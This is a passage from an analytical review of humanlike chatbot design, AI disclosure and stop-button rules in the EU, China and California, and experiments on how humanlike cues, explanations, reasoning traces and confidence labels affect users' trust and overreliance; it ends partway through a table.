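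The complaint about typing is the weakest. Language models generate text piece by piece, and most chatbots display the pieces as they arrive, although Bhat and Long say a chatbot usually has its full reply ready almost at once and reveals it slowly for effect. A user may still mistake the gradual display for a person pausing to think, but showing the reply only once it is complete would just make the user wait longer. The audit also didn't measure what users believed, and Bhat and Long say it was not meant to establish cause and effect.

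*Humanizing Machines* offers the main defence of humanlike design. It argues that research has focused on harm and given designers little help in deciding when a humanlike feature is useful. It proposes adjusting each feature to the system's abilities, the purpose of the conversation and the user's culture. A friendly avatar may help a child learn, for example, while a government service should make its official identity plain. The hedge "maybe" sounds polite to Americans but evasive to Koreans, according to research the paper cites. Manzini and colleagues also accept some humanlike features. They suggest that a friendly manner could encourage a pupil to work with an AI tutor on calculus without creating false beliefs about what the tutor can do.

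Judging features one by one is sensible, but the paper's judgements are open to question. It lists mental health as a good setting for displays of empathy and reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues fear misplaced trust most in that setting, because a user in crisis may have nobody else to turn to. The paper also claims that humanlike reasoning makes medical and legal systems easier to oversee, yet it defines the relevant features as behaviour that suggests deliberation "even when no such process exists". A doctor who reads a persuasive argument from medical ethics learns little about the system if the argument played no part in producing the recommendation. The paper reports no user studies and acknowledges that its claims have not been directly tested.

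It also suggests letting users adjust how humanlike an assistant is. This would suit someone who finds small talk irritating, but it would protect lonely users less well. Akbulut and colleagues report that loneliness makes people more inclined to see human qualities in machines, so the users most at risk might turn the setting up.

The party planner shows how a designer might compare particular features:

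| Humanlike feature | Possible use | Belief it may wrongly encourage | Plainer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sad the restaurant is full" | None for the booking | The assistant has feelings | "The restaurant is full" |
| "I remember you like Thai food" | Saves repeating a preference | It remembers everything the user said | Show the saved preference and let the user change it |
| "I've checked the terms" | Reports progress | It read them as carefully as a person would | "Refundable until six", with a link to the terms |
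| A realistic voice | Works when hands and eyes are busy | It understands as much as a person who speaks that well | A clear voice that is recognisably synthetic |

The critics have the better argument about the first row, because software can report that a restaurant is full without claiming to be sad about it, and the user loses nothing if that claim is removed. The defenders are right that memory and speech can be useful, and designers can often keep these functions while correcting the false impression they give. Experiments are needed to find out whether users judge better with a synthetic voice than with a realistic one.

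### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the power to stop a system, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used to select job applicants, decide who gets credit or mark exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. An ordinary party-planning assistant is not high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants probably is.

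The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build the necessary controls into the product or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 describes what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

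This covers most of the controls a user of an assistant might want, but the article gives them to the overseer. In a hiring system, the overseer is someone at the employer, and the applicant, who has the most to lose from a wrong ranking, gets none of these controls.

The article also doesn't specify how quickly the system must stop or define a safe state. If rejection letters are still waiting in a mail service's queue when the agent stops, the state is arguably unsafe until someone cancels them. The article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A training slide might achieve that without making anyone better at spotting errors.

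These duties do not apply yet because the 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit, sixteen months later than first planned. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they will now apply from 2 August 2028.

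The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attribute the new law to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They also explain two changes in substance. A system intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience does not count as performing a safety function, so an assistant built into a product is less likely to be classified as high-risk. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the earlier law required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. This second change could weaken oversight in practice, because the person overseeing a system needs to know when to press the stop button.

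### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 covers many more assistants than Article 14, and its rule on interactive systems has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, except where this is obvious or for certain systems used in law enforcement. The Omnibus gave some providers more time, but only to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that this extension does not cover the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

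The article does not prescribe a format. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give detailed advice, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the guidelines, a clear notice such as "You are interacting with an AI system" at the start of a conversation will usually be enough. Calling the software an "assistant" is not enough, because a human can be an assistant too. A line in the terms and conditions is also not enough, and neither is a statement that the system "uses LLMs", which many people would not understand. A voice assistant should give the notice in spoken words, because a special tone is not enough on its own.

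The European Commission goes further for agents, which should disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting, even to people who never chose to use them. If an agent planning a party emails a restaurant owner, it should tell the owner both facts. The notice is unnecessary if the user reads the agent's draft properly and sends it personally, because the owner is then corresponding with a person. A provider can't avoid the duty merely by giving someone the option to review the messages.

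The agent should also identify itself to its own user at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back. An approval prompt would then have to make clear that an AI is asking. A user deciding whether to pay the deposit already knows that, but Article 50 does not require the prompt to include the amount or the refund deadline.

The Commission says the "obvious" exception should apply only where there is "almost no doubt left" that the person is dealing with an AI. Knowing that chatbots exist is not enough. A coding assistant available only to professional developers can qualify, and so can one for trained staff inside a company. A coding agent that hobbyists could also download probably would not. Simple code completion is outside the rule because the Commission does not regard it as direct interaction.

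The guidelines mention contexts that call for reminders as well as a first notice: companion apps, financial and health advice, vulnerable users, and cases where people need to stay aware of what an agent is doing and keep control of it. They don't specify how often reminders should appear, but they warn that people stop noticing repeated banners, a problem much like approval fatigue. An assistant must also answer truthfully whenever someone asks whether it is an AI, which doesn't cause this problem because the person wants to know.

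According to the Commission, the notice that users are dealing with an AI is partly meant to help them avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. But if 20 of an assistant's 100 suggestions are wrong, knowing that it is an AI doesn't tell the user which 20. A warier user might reject more of the wrong suggestions but also more of the right ones, so overreliance would fall while underreliance rose. Experiments on disclosure can show which effect is larger. A stronger justification for the rule is that people have an interest in knowing whom they are dealing with, whether or not the notice improves their judgement.

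### China and California

China and California have focused on services that people use for companionship. China's rules on humanlike interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. The draft applied to providers whose services to the public in China imitate human personality, thinking and communication and interact with users emotionally, though details may have changed in the final version.

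Under the draft, the provider had to tell users prominently that they were interacting with an AI, and repeat the message when they first used the service, logged in again, or showed signs of becoming dependent on it. After two hours of continuous use, it had to suggest a break. A service offering emotional companionship had to be easy to leave, and had to stop promptly when the user pressed a button or typed a phrase asking to leave. The draft also barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or encourage addiction.

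That ban directly addresses the critics' concern about attachment, which a notice may not. It would be hard to enforce, because a provider can say that it made the assistant warm in order to be helpful. The draft also left unclear what counts as emotional interaction. Cheerfully helping to plan a party might not qualify, but the same general assistant could later console the user about a divorce.

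California's Senate Bill 243 has applied since 1 January 2026 to operators of "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, and certain stand-alone voice assistants. Because of the word "only", a general assistant that people use for both spreadsheets and companionship may not fit the exclusion. The law does not specify how much use for companionship would make an assistant a companion chatbot.

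California requires the operator of a companion chatbot to display a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is. The EU requires a notice unless it is obvious that the chatbot is not human. A chatbot whose nature is unclear, but which would not mislead a reasonable person, could therefore need a notice in the EU but not in California.

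California's rules are stricter when the operator knows a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. For users of any age, the operator must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages, so courts may eventually clarify some of the law's definitions.

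Neither the Chinese draft nor the California law gives users a way to undo an agent's actions. The Chinese draft's right to leave only lets them end a conversation.

### A developer's off switch and a user's stop button

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies that build the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. A Senate bill announced in September would add an "emergency button", according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

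These bills are meant for a system that has become dangerous, for example by breaking into other companies' computers. Halting it could interrupt critical services that depend on the model, and IT Brew points out that if a business has built the model into its own software, it is unclear who should decide whether to halt it. A user who wants to stop the party planner from paying a deposit only needs to stop one task, but must be able to do so at a time they choose, without asking the developer or cutting off anyone else.

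## Experiments on humanlike appearance, voice and manner

The case against humanlike design is that humanlike features lead people to see an assistant as more human, and that this leads them to trust it more than they should. Researchers can test both claims by randomly assigning people to different versions of the same assistant. The evidence supports the first claim fairly well, but support for the second is much weaker, partly because researchers usually ask people how much they trust an assistant and seldom measure how often people accept its wrong answers.

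### A chatbot in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with a total of 3,500 people. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own languages with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, on everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI and instructed the model not to claim a body or feelings. Even so, 68% of participants rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious. About three-quarters said they would prefer a more humanlike AI system, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep adding such features.

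The figure for consciousness probably overstates what people believed, because people may answer "yes" to a direct question about something they would never have raised themselves. When participants explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view, 22.5% how fast it replied, and fewer than 0.5% consciousness. These percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the comments and often disagreed with the human coders, who often disagreed with each other.

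The second study was a true experiment with 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. It varied the chatbot's "design characteristics", or how it looked and delivered its replies, and its "conversational sociability", or how it treated the user. The humanlike versions had a human emoji, a local first name such as Alex, informal language, and replies that varied in length and speed. The machine-like versions had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral, uniform replies. The sociable versions were warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable versions kept to facts and the task. Combining the two factors gave four chatbots, and each participant talked to one.

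The humanlike design raised the average rating by 0.20 on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike. The sociable manner raised it by 0.18, and both together raised it by 0.39, about the sum of their separate effects. Neither changed how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed to people.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with survey questions and a trust game. They asked participants how much they trusted the chatbot, whether they thought its information was correct, and whether they would trust it more than other people. In the game, participants received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The points they sent tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return. A participant who sent 50 kept 50 and gave the chatbot 150. If it returned half, the participant ended up with 125 points, and if it returned nothing, with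 50.

People sent almost as much to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one. The gap was 0.002 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices varied), and the analysis ruled out an average gap larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Stated trust did not rise significantly either. People sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot, by a quarter of a standard deviation, but that chatbot also wrote more, which may have encouraged them.

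The paper suggests that trust didn't change because people didn't think the friendlier chatbot was any more competent. That is plausible, but the rules of the game may also have contributed. The researchers told participants that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so even participants who liked the chatbot had a reason to hold money back.

The trust game improves on questionnaires by measuring behaviour, but it doesn't measure reliance on an assistant's output. The chatbot gave no planted wrong answers for participants to accept or reject. A person might refuse to send points to a self-interested machine and still believe what it says about a refund deadline. The paper concludes that humanlike design did not cause too much trust in these everyday conversations, but its measures support only the narrower claim that humanlike design did not make people say they trusted the chatbot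 more or risk more money on it.

The differences between countries are harder to interpret. In the first study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the same chatbot as more humanlike (average 4.0 out of 5) than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.3), but people in different countries may use rating scales differently. In the second study, the most humanlike version had a statistically significant effect on anthropomorphism only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, although according to the paper's summary, humanlike design raised anthropomorphism in every country.

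With humanlike features, Brazilian participants reported more trust in the chatbot, more willingness to use it again, and a stronger sense that it could be a friend. In Japan, the humanlike design without the sociable manner lowered all three. But only about 100 people in each country used each version, too few to detect any but fairly large effects. The country analysis also makes 108 comparisons (three versions on six outcomes in six countries), so about five would look significant by chance even if the design made no difference. The contrast between Brazil and Japan should be tested in a larger experiment before anyone bases a design on it, but it is a reason not to assume that an American result applies to everyone.

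The study has other limitations. The researchers excluded about 1,200 people from the second study, a third of those who took part, mostly for failing an attention check. This is normal practice, but people who skim may be the most likely to accept a wrong answer. Because of an upload error, the researchers never formally registered their plan for the second study, so outsiders cannot check which analyses they chose in advance. All four researchers did the work at Google, which sells a competing chatbot, although they report that the company had no part in the design or analysis. GPT-4o was sociable by default, so even the "machine-like" version may have seemed quite friendly, and a starker contrast might have affected trust. Participants exchanged only text with the August 2024 chatbot, and people may respond differently to a recent assistant that speaks and pays for things.

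### Pictures, names, wording and voices

A human name, a warm tone and emojis may make a chatbot seem more human, but if an experiment adds them all at once, designers cannot tell which to remove. Reani, He and Bao (2026) varied three cues separately in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*. Their 1,256 participants, nearly all American, asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings, then rated how human it seemed on a seven-point scale.

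| Cue | Machine-like version | Humanlike version | Change in how human it seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and manner | Distant and procedural | Warm, with small talk | +0.29 |
| Picture | A computer | A photograph of a person | +0.20 |
| Name | A bot number | "David" | +0.01 |

The name made no difference, and the photograph's effect was borderline significant. None of the cues, alone or in combination, significantly changed trust. This matches the result from the six countries, even though trust matters more with a financial adviser than in a chat about food.

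The paper nevertheless concludes that anthropomorphism increases trust and thereby makes advice seem less risky, because participants who saw the adviser as more human also tended to trust it more, whichever version they had used. The correlation was 0.59 for trust based on warmth and 0.39 for trust based on competence, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But the researchers randomly assigned only the pictures and names participants saw, not how human the adviser seemed to them, so these correlations don't establish that seeing it as human increased trust. People who like chatbots may rate them highly on both humanity and trustworthiness, or people may come to see an adviser as more human because they already trust it.

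The link between perceived humanness and lower perceived risk is weaker still. Participants who saw the adviser as more human rated its advice as slightly riskier overall, and this association was strongest among those who said they knew most about finance. The association with lower risk appears only when a statistical model separates out the part of the relationship that runs through trust in the adviser's competence. Reani and colleagues also asked only for ratings, not investment decisions, and no recommendation was identifiably wrong, so the experiment measured stated trust and not reliance.

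Reani and colleagues describe an experiment in which Aubel and colleagues changed only the appearance of a banking assistant. A highly humanlike appearance made the assistant seem riskier, though perceived risk did not rise or fall steadily as the assistant became more humanlike. This result resembles the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a figure that looks almost but not quite human.

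*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment that directly tested wording and voice. The 2,165 American participants read answers from a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system", and some also heard the answers spoken.

According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks and remedies, the pronoun "I" did not make people see the system as more human overall. Its effects on perceived accuracy and risk were limited and sometimes ran in opposite directions, depending on the context. *Humanizing Machines* cites the same experiment, with others, as evidence that first-person pronouns make output seem more credible and less risky to users, but omits the dependence on context. The review concludes more cautiously that designers should avoid wording that implies a human identity, feelings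 or personal opinions, but need not treat every "I" as equally misleading.

Speech had a clearer effect. Participants who heard the answers as well as reading them saw the system as more human and rated its information as more accurate. Critics of humanlike design worry about this kind of effect, because hearing an answer aloud is no evidence that it is true. But the ratings measured only belief, and the experiment did not establish whether people who also hear a false answer are more likely to act on it, or less likely to check it, than people who only read it.

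Older experiments also found effects on trust, but often changed several features at once. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) describes one by Waytz and colleagues, in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had humanlike features, including a name, a gender and a voice. The effect of the voice therefore can't be separated from that of the other features. Riding in a driving simulator also differs from reading restaurant terms, because the passenger can see at once whether the car is staying on the road.

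### When the assistant is often wrong

An experiment has to vary both an assistant's manner and its accuracy to test whether a pleasant manner keeps people listening to an unreliable assistant. *Human or machine?* (Bailey, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, did this with 44 participants, mostly students.

Participants saw 30 images and had 90 seconds to work out where in the world each one came from. Two teammates, supposedly a person and an AI, helped them, but Bailey had written both teammates' answers in advance. The AI was right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% for the others, while the "human" was right only 30% of the time. The humanlike version of the AI called itself Pixie and wrote warmly, and the plain version just stated its answer. After each image, participants moved a slider from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI) to show which teammate had influenced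 them more, and then saw the correct answer.

| AI teammate | Influence if 90% accurate | Influence if 60% accurate | Participants' own score with the 90% AI | Participants' own score with the 60% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77 | 62 | 73% | 46% |
| Humanlike | 69 | 65 | 69% | 54% |

The plain AI's influence was 15 points lower when it was less accurate, while the humanlike AI's was only about 4 points lower. If that pattern is real, a warm manner makes people less sensitive to an AI's accuracy, so their trust is less well calibrated. But each group had only 11 people, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.042; chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 4% of the time).

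The figures don't support Bailey's further claim that participants trusted the humanlike AI more than the plain one when reliability was low. The gap was about 4 points, well within what chance could produce (p = 0.73). When participants stated their trust directly at the end, it depended on how accurate the AI had been, and the AI's manner had no clear effect.

Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored about 90% with the accurate version and 60% with the other. All four groups scored lower because they gave too much weight to their own guesses or to the weaker teammate, which is underreliance. In this task, underreliance was a larger error than any overreliance caused by warmth.

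The slider comes closer to measuring reliance than a trust questionnaire does, because people moved it after making an actual decision. But it still records only what they thought had influenced them. The two teammates usually gave different answers, so counting how often people chose each teammate's answer, and how often the chosen answer was wrong, would have measured reliance directly.

In a second experiment, Bailey gave the AI emojis and again varied its accuracy. Emojis could create a sense of social connection and trust, depending on how reliable the AI was. A third experiment tested whether the AI should adapt its manner to its teammate's social expectations. A good match could increase trust, but a poor match had a greater effect and could reduce both trust and performance.

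Humanlike features may also make failures more damaging to the company that adds them. *Humanizing Machines* reports evidence that these features raise users' expectations, so that a single failure causes sharper anger and lower satisfaction. This is in tension with the idea that warmth makes users more forgiving of mistakes. The setting may explain part of the difference, since a customer with an unresolved complaint has more reason to be angry than a student who misplaces a photograph.

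Deng, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks*, registered an experiment on people who hand their shopping to an AI, a task closer to what agents now do for their users. They planned to assign about 300 people to each of four groups, whose agents would offer explanations, humanlike features, both or neither. The plan combined questions about trust with a trust game, so it could detect people whose stated trust differed from what they did with their money. The registration contains no results. A trust game, even one about shopping, also cannot show whether people would notice that the agent had bought the wrong thing.

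### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Everyone in the ten-country study knew they were talking to an AI, and most still called it humanlike. To find out whether a notice disclosing the AI changes what people do, researchers have to compare people who receive it with people who don't, or tell people different things about who or what they are talking to.

In the best-known comparison, *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Purchases fell by almost 80% when customers were told before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot. These customers cut the calls short and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed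 the same script.

The experiment recorded real behaviour on a large scale, but it doesn't show that the notice improved customers' judgement. A customer who hung up may have avoided a bad purchase or missed a good one, and the sales figures don't show which. The calls also took place when few people expected a machine to hold a fluent conversation, so the same notice might surprise customers much less today.

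In other settings, people are more open when they think they are dealing with a machine. In *It's only a computer* (Lucas and colleagues, 2014), people answered personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer was running it reported less fear of revealing things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was operating it. This openness may help a doctor who needs honest answers, but it could compromise users' privacy with a commercial assistant that stores what it hears.

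People may be slower to react to bad outcomes when they know their partner is an AI. *AI与人谁更可信?* ("AI or people: which is more trustworthy?") describes a repeated trust game in which players cut their investment more steeply for human partners than for AI partners when the chance of getting money back was lower. With an AI partner, they reacted less to bad outcomes and settled at a higher level of investment. Players may have attributed a person's poor return to selfishness and a machine's to bad luck. The result contradicts the assumption that an "AI" label always makes people more cautious.

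These experiments do not vary how often people are told that they are dealing with an AI, so they cannot settle whether repeated reminders help. Supporters of reminders argue that people may forget a notice given at the start of a conversation after hours of warm, fluent talk. A well-timed reminder might then prompt them to check a claim or take a break.

Reminders could also do harm. A lonely person who confides in a chatbot usually knows it isn't human, so the reminder tells them nothing new. If it arrives while they are describing a bereavement or thoughts of suicide, they may feel rebuffed by the only listener they have. They might then stop talking without turning to anyone else. The interviews by Lucas and colleagues suggest the opposite risk, that a reminder reassures some people that nobody is judging them and leads them to reveal more. Neither harm is certain, and both would depend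 on the reminder's wording and timing. To find out, researchers would need to assign users to different reminder schedules for several weeks, then measure their distress, their trust and whether they sought human help. Without such evidence, there is little basis for judging whether California's three-hour interval for minors is too long or too short.

### Short sessions and long use

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, or an hour at most, and gave people assigned tasks. Participants in the finance experiment could not lose their savings, and those who guessed locations had no stake in the answer beyond doing well. People may be more careful when a mistake has consequences for them, or less careful when they are busy and have delegated the task many times before.

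The effect of a friendly voice on trust may fade over time if people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, as Heyselaar suggested. It may also grow as an assistant remembers more about its user and the conversations become more personal. Experience can also improve calibration, but only if people find out when the assistant was wrong. Bailey's participants saw the correct answer after every image. Someone who uses an assistant at home seldom gets such feedback, and would mistake a long run of errors they didn't notice for successes.

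*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a longer study, in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. At first, the voice versions seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did. This advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice, a change that a test lasting a few minutes would have missed.

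People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever version they had. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the other way round. The experiment measured wellbeing and dependence, but not whether people check an assistant's work less carefully after a month of talking to it.

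## Experiments on explanations, sources and expressed doubt

Experiments on explanations often measure overreliance, unlike most experiments on humanlike design. They have generally found that people accept more of an assistant's answers, including more wrong ones, when it explains them.

### Why explanations persuade

People who don't know a restaurant's refund terms tend to hesitate or become vague when asked to explain them, so a clear explanation from a person is some evidence that they know the terms. A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Users therefore learn little about whether an answer is correct from its fluency, but judging by fluency is quicker than examining the argument.

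Users may also mistake an explanation for an account of how the assistant reached its answer. An explanation can support an answer without having played any part in producing it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), nine of sixteen people observed using ChatGPT thought its explanations were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, especially when it listed steps or cited sources.

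In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with older AI systems whether or not the systems were right. To see whether the same holds for language models, Kim and colleagues gave 308 Americans eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta got half of them wrong. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

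| What came with the answer | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Explanations alone reduced underreliance by 11 percentage points but raised overreliance by nearly 5. They also discouraged follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong, the share of people who wanted to ask one fell from 65% to 28%.

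Overreliance was high throughout, partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what participants already believed. This makes the differences between the rows more informative than the absolute levels.

### Making answers cheaper to check

One proposed remedy is to give explanations that make an answer easier to check than to work out again. A route through a maze may take minutes to find but only seconds to check once it is drawn. If the party planner writes that the deposit is refundable because the restaurant has a flexible policy, the user still has to find the terms. A link to the relevant clause lets them check almost at once.

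Earlier researchers disagreed about how often explanations help. Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance, while Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that they rarely make a person and an AI together perform better than either alone. Both could be right if most explanations contain nothing that people can easily check.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources on their own reduced overreliance by 10 points and underreliance by 6, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones rather than just making them more suspicious. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Those who opened one took about twice as long over the question and still accepted 63% of wrong answers, compared with 76% when people had sources but didn't open them. Since participants chose whether to click, the difference may partly reflect the kind of person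 who checks sources.

Some participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. This did little harm here because the links were real and mostly accurate, but it would increase overreliance on an assistant that cites irrelevant pages.

Adding an explanation to the sources raised overreliance again but also reduced underreliance. Whether it is worth adding depends on how accurate the assistant is and how serious its errors are. If the assistant is right 90 times in 100, and people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, they would reject about 24 right answers and accept 7 wrong ones with sources alone. With an explanation added, they would reject 18 and accept 8. Accepting six more right answers is worth roughly one more error for restaurant suggestions, but not when the error loses a $500 deposit.

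An explanation can also contain evidence that the answer is wrong. Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations did not. The contradictions occurred in only three of the twelve questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions.

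### When the assistant shows its reasoning

Many recent models generate intermediate steps before they answer, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought. DeepSeek's R1 makes the full trace available, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary. What people do after reading a trace is a separate question from whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

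In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people R1's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The experiment compared five ways of presenting the answers, with 25 people in each group.

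| What came with the answer | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 54.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 34.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 26.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 32.3% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning trace raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not raise their acceptance of wrong ones. Showing them a one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right. That conclusion fits the one-sided argument better.

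Overreliance was lowest among readers who saw arguments for and against an answer, perhaps because the arguments against gave them a specific doubt to consider. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and chance could easily produce a seven-point gap between groups that small. The main text includes no significance tests. A larger experiment would have to confirm the advantage before designers could rely on it.

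The paper also measures "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% among those who saw the full trace. The measure is useful for deciding whether to act on an answer one has accepted, but it mixes two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, so it falls when people accept more right answers even if they catch no more errors.

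Readers found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 56.5% of cases. They found the one-sided argument helpful for this in 83% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards and it could not describe R1's reasoning. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). Some of this may come from the problems themselves, because a model that is making mistakes may also produce a more confusing trace. Still, whether readers felt they had understood the reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

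The study deliberately gave these participants little means of checking anything. In everyday use, people may know the subject or be able to look up the answer. Among participants who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution judged 80% of cases correctly, and those who said they could not solve the problem judged 47% correctly. Everyday assistants are also wrong less than half the time, so overreliance does less harm on average, but people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

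Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning protects users only if they notice its flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one model's moral judgement of a situation shown in a picture and a short text, along with the model's reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted a flaw in the rest, then asked participants whether what they had read contained a factual or logical error.

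| Planted flaw | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

People were worst at noticing missing steps. If the party planner explains its choice of restaurant by cuisine, price and distance but never considers the refund terms, every sentence may be true, so the user has nothing to object to. Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models without planting errors, although another model classified most of it.

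Readers who noticed a flaw in the reasoning rated their trust in the system at 1.99 on a seven-point scale. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 given by readers of sound reasoning. This suggests that people discount reasoning once they notice a flaw, although some may have looked harder for one because they already disagreed with the verdict. In ordinary use they would probably notice fewer flaws, since nobody would ask them whether the reasoning contained an error. Reasoning about moral questions may also be unusually hard to scrutinise, because readers have their own view of the verdict and no agreed answer to check it against.

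### Confidence scores

An assistant can state how likely it is to be right instead of giving reasons. Its confidence is calibrated if it is right as often as it predicts. Of 100 answers it marks 80% sure, 80 should be right. It is overconfident if only 60 are right and underconfident if 95 are.

A calibrated confidence score can still be of little use. An assistant that marks every answer 80% sure and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help the user tell which 20% are wrong. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability without making their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones among those with similar scores.

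Researchers had paid less attention to misleading confidence scores. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people twenty logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for half the puzzles. The label was appropriate for eight puzzles (high confidence when the advice was right, low when it was wrong), reversed for seven, and medium for the other five.

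| | Label fitted the advice | Label misled |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
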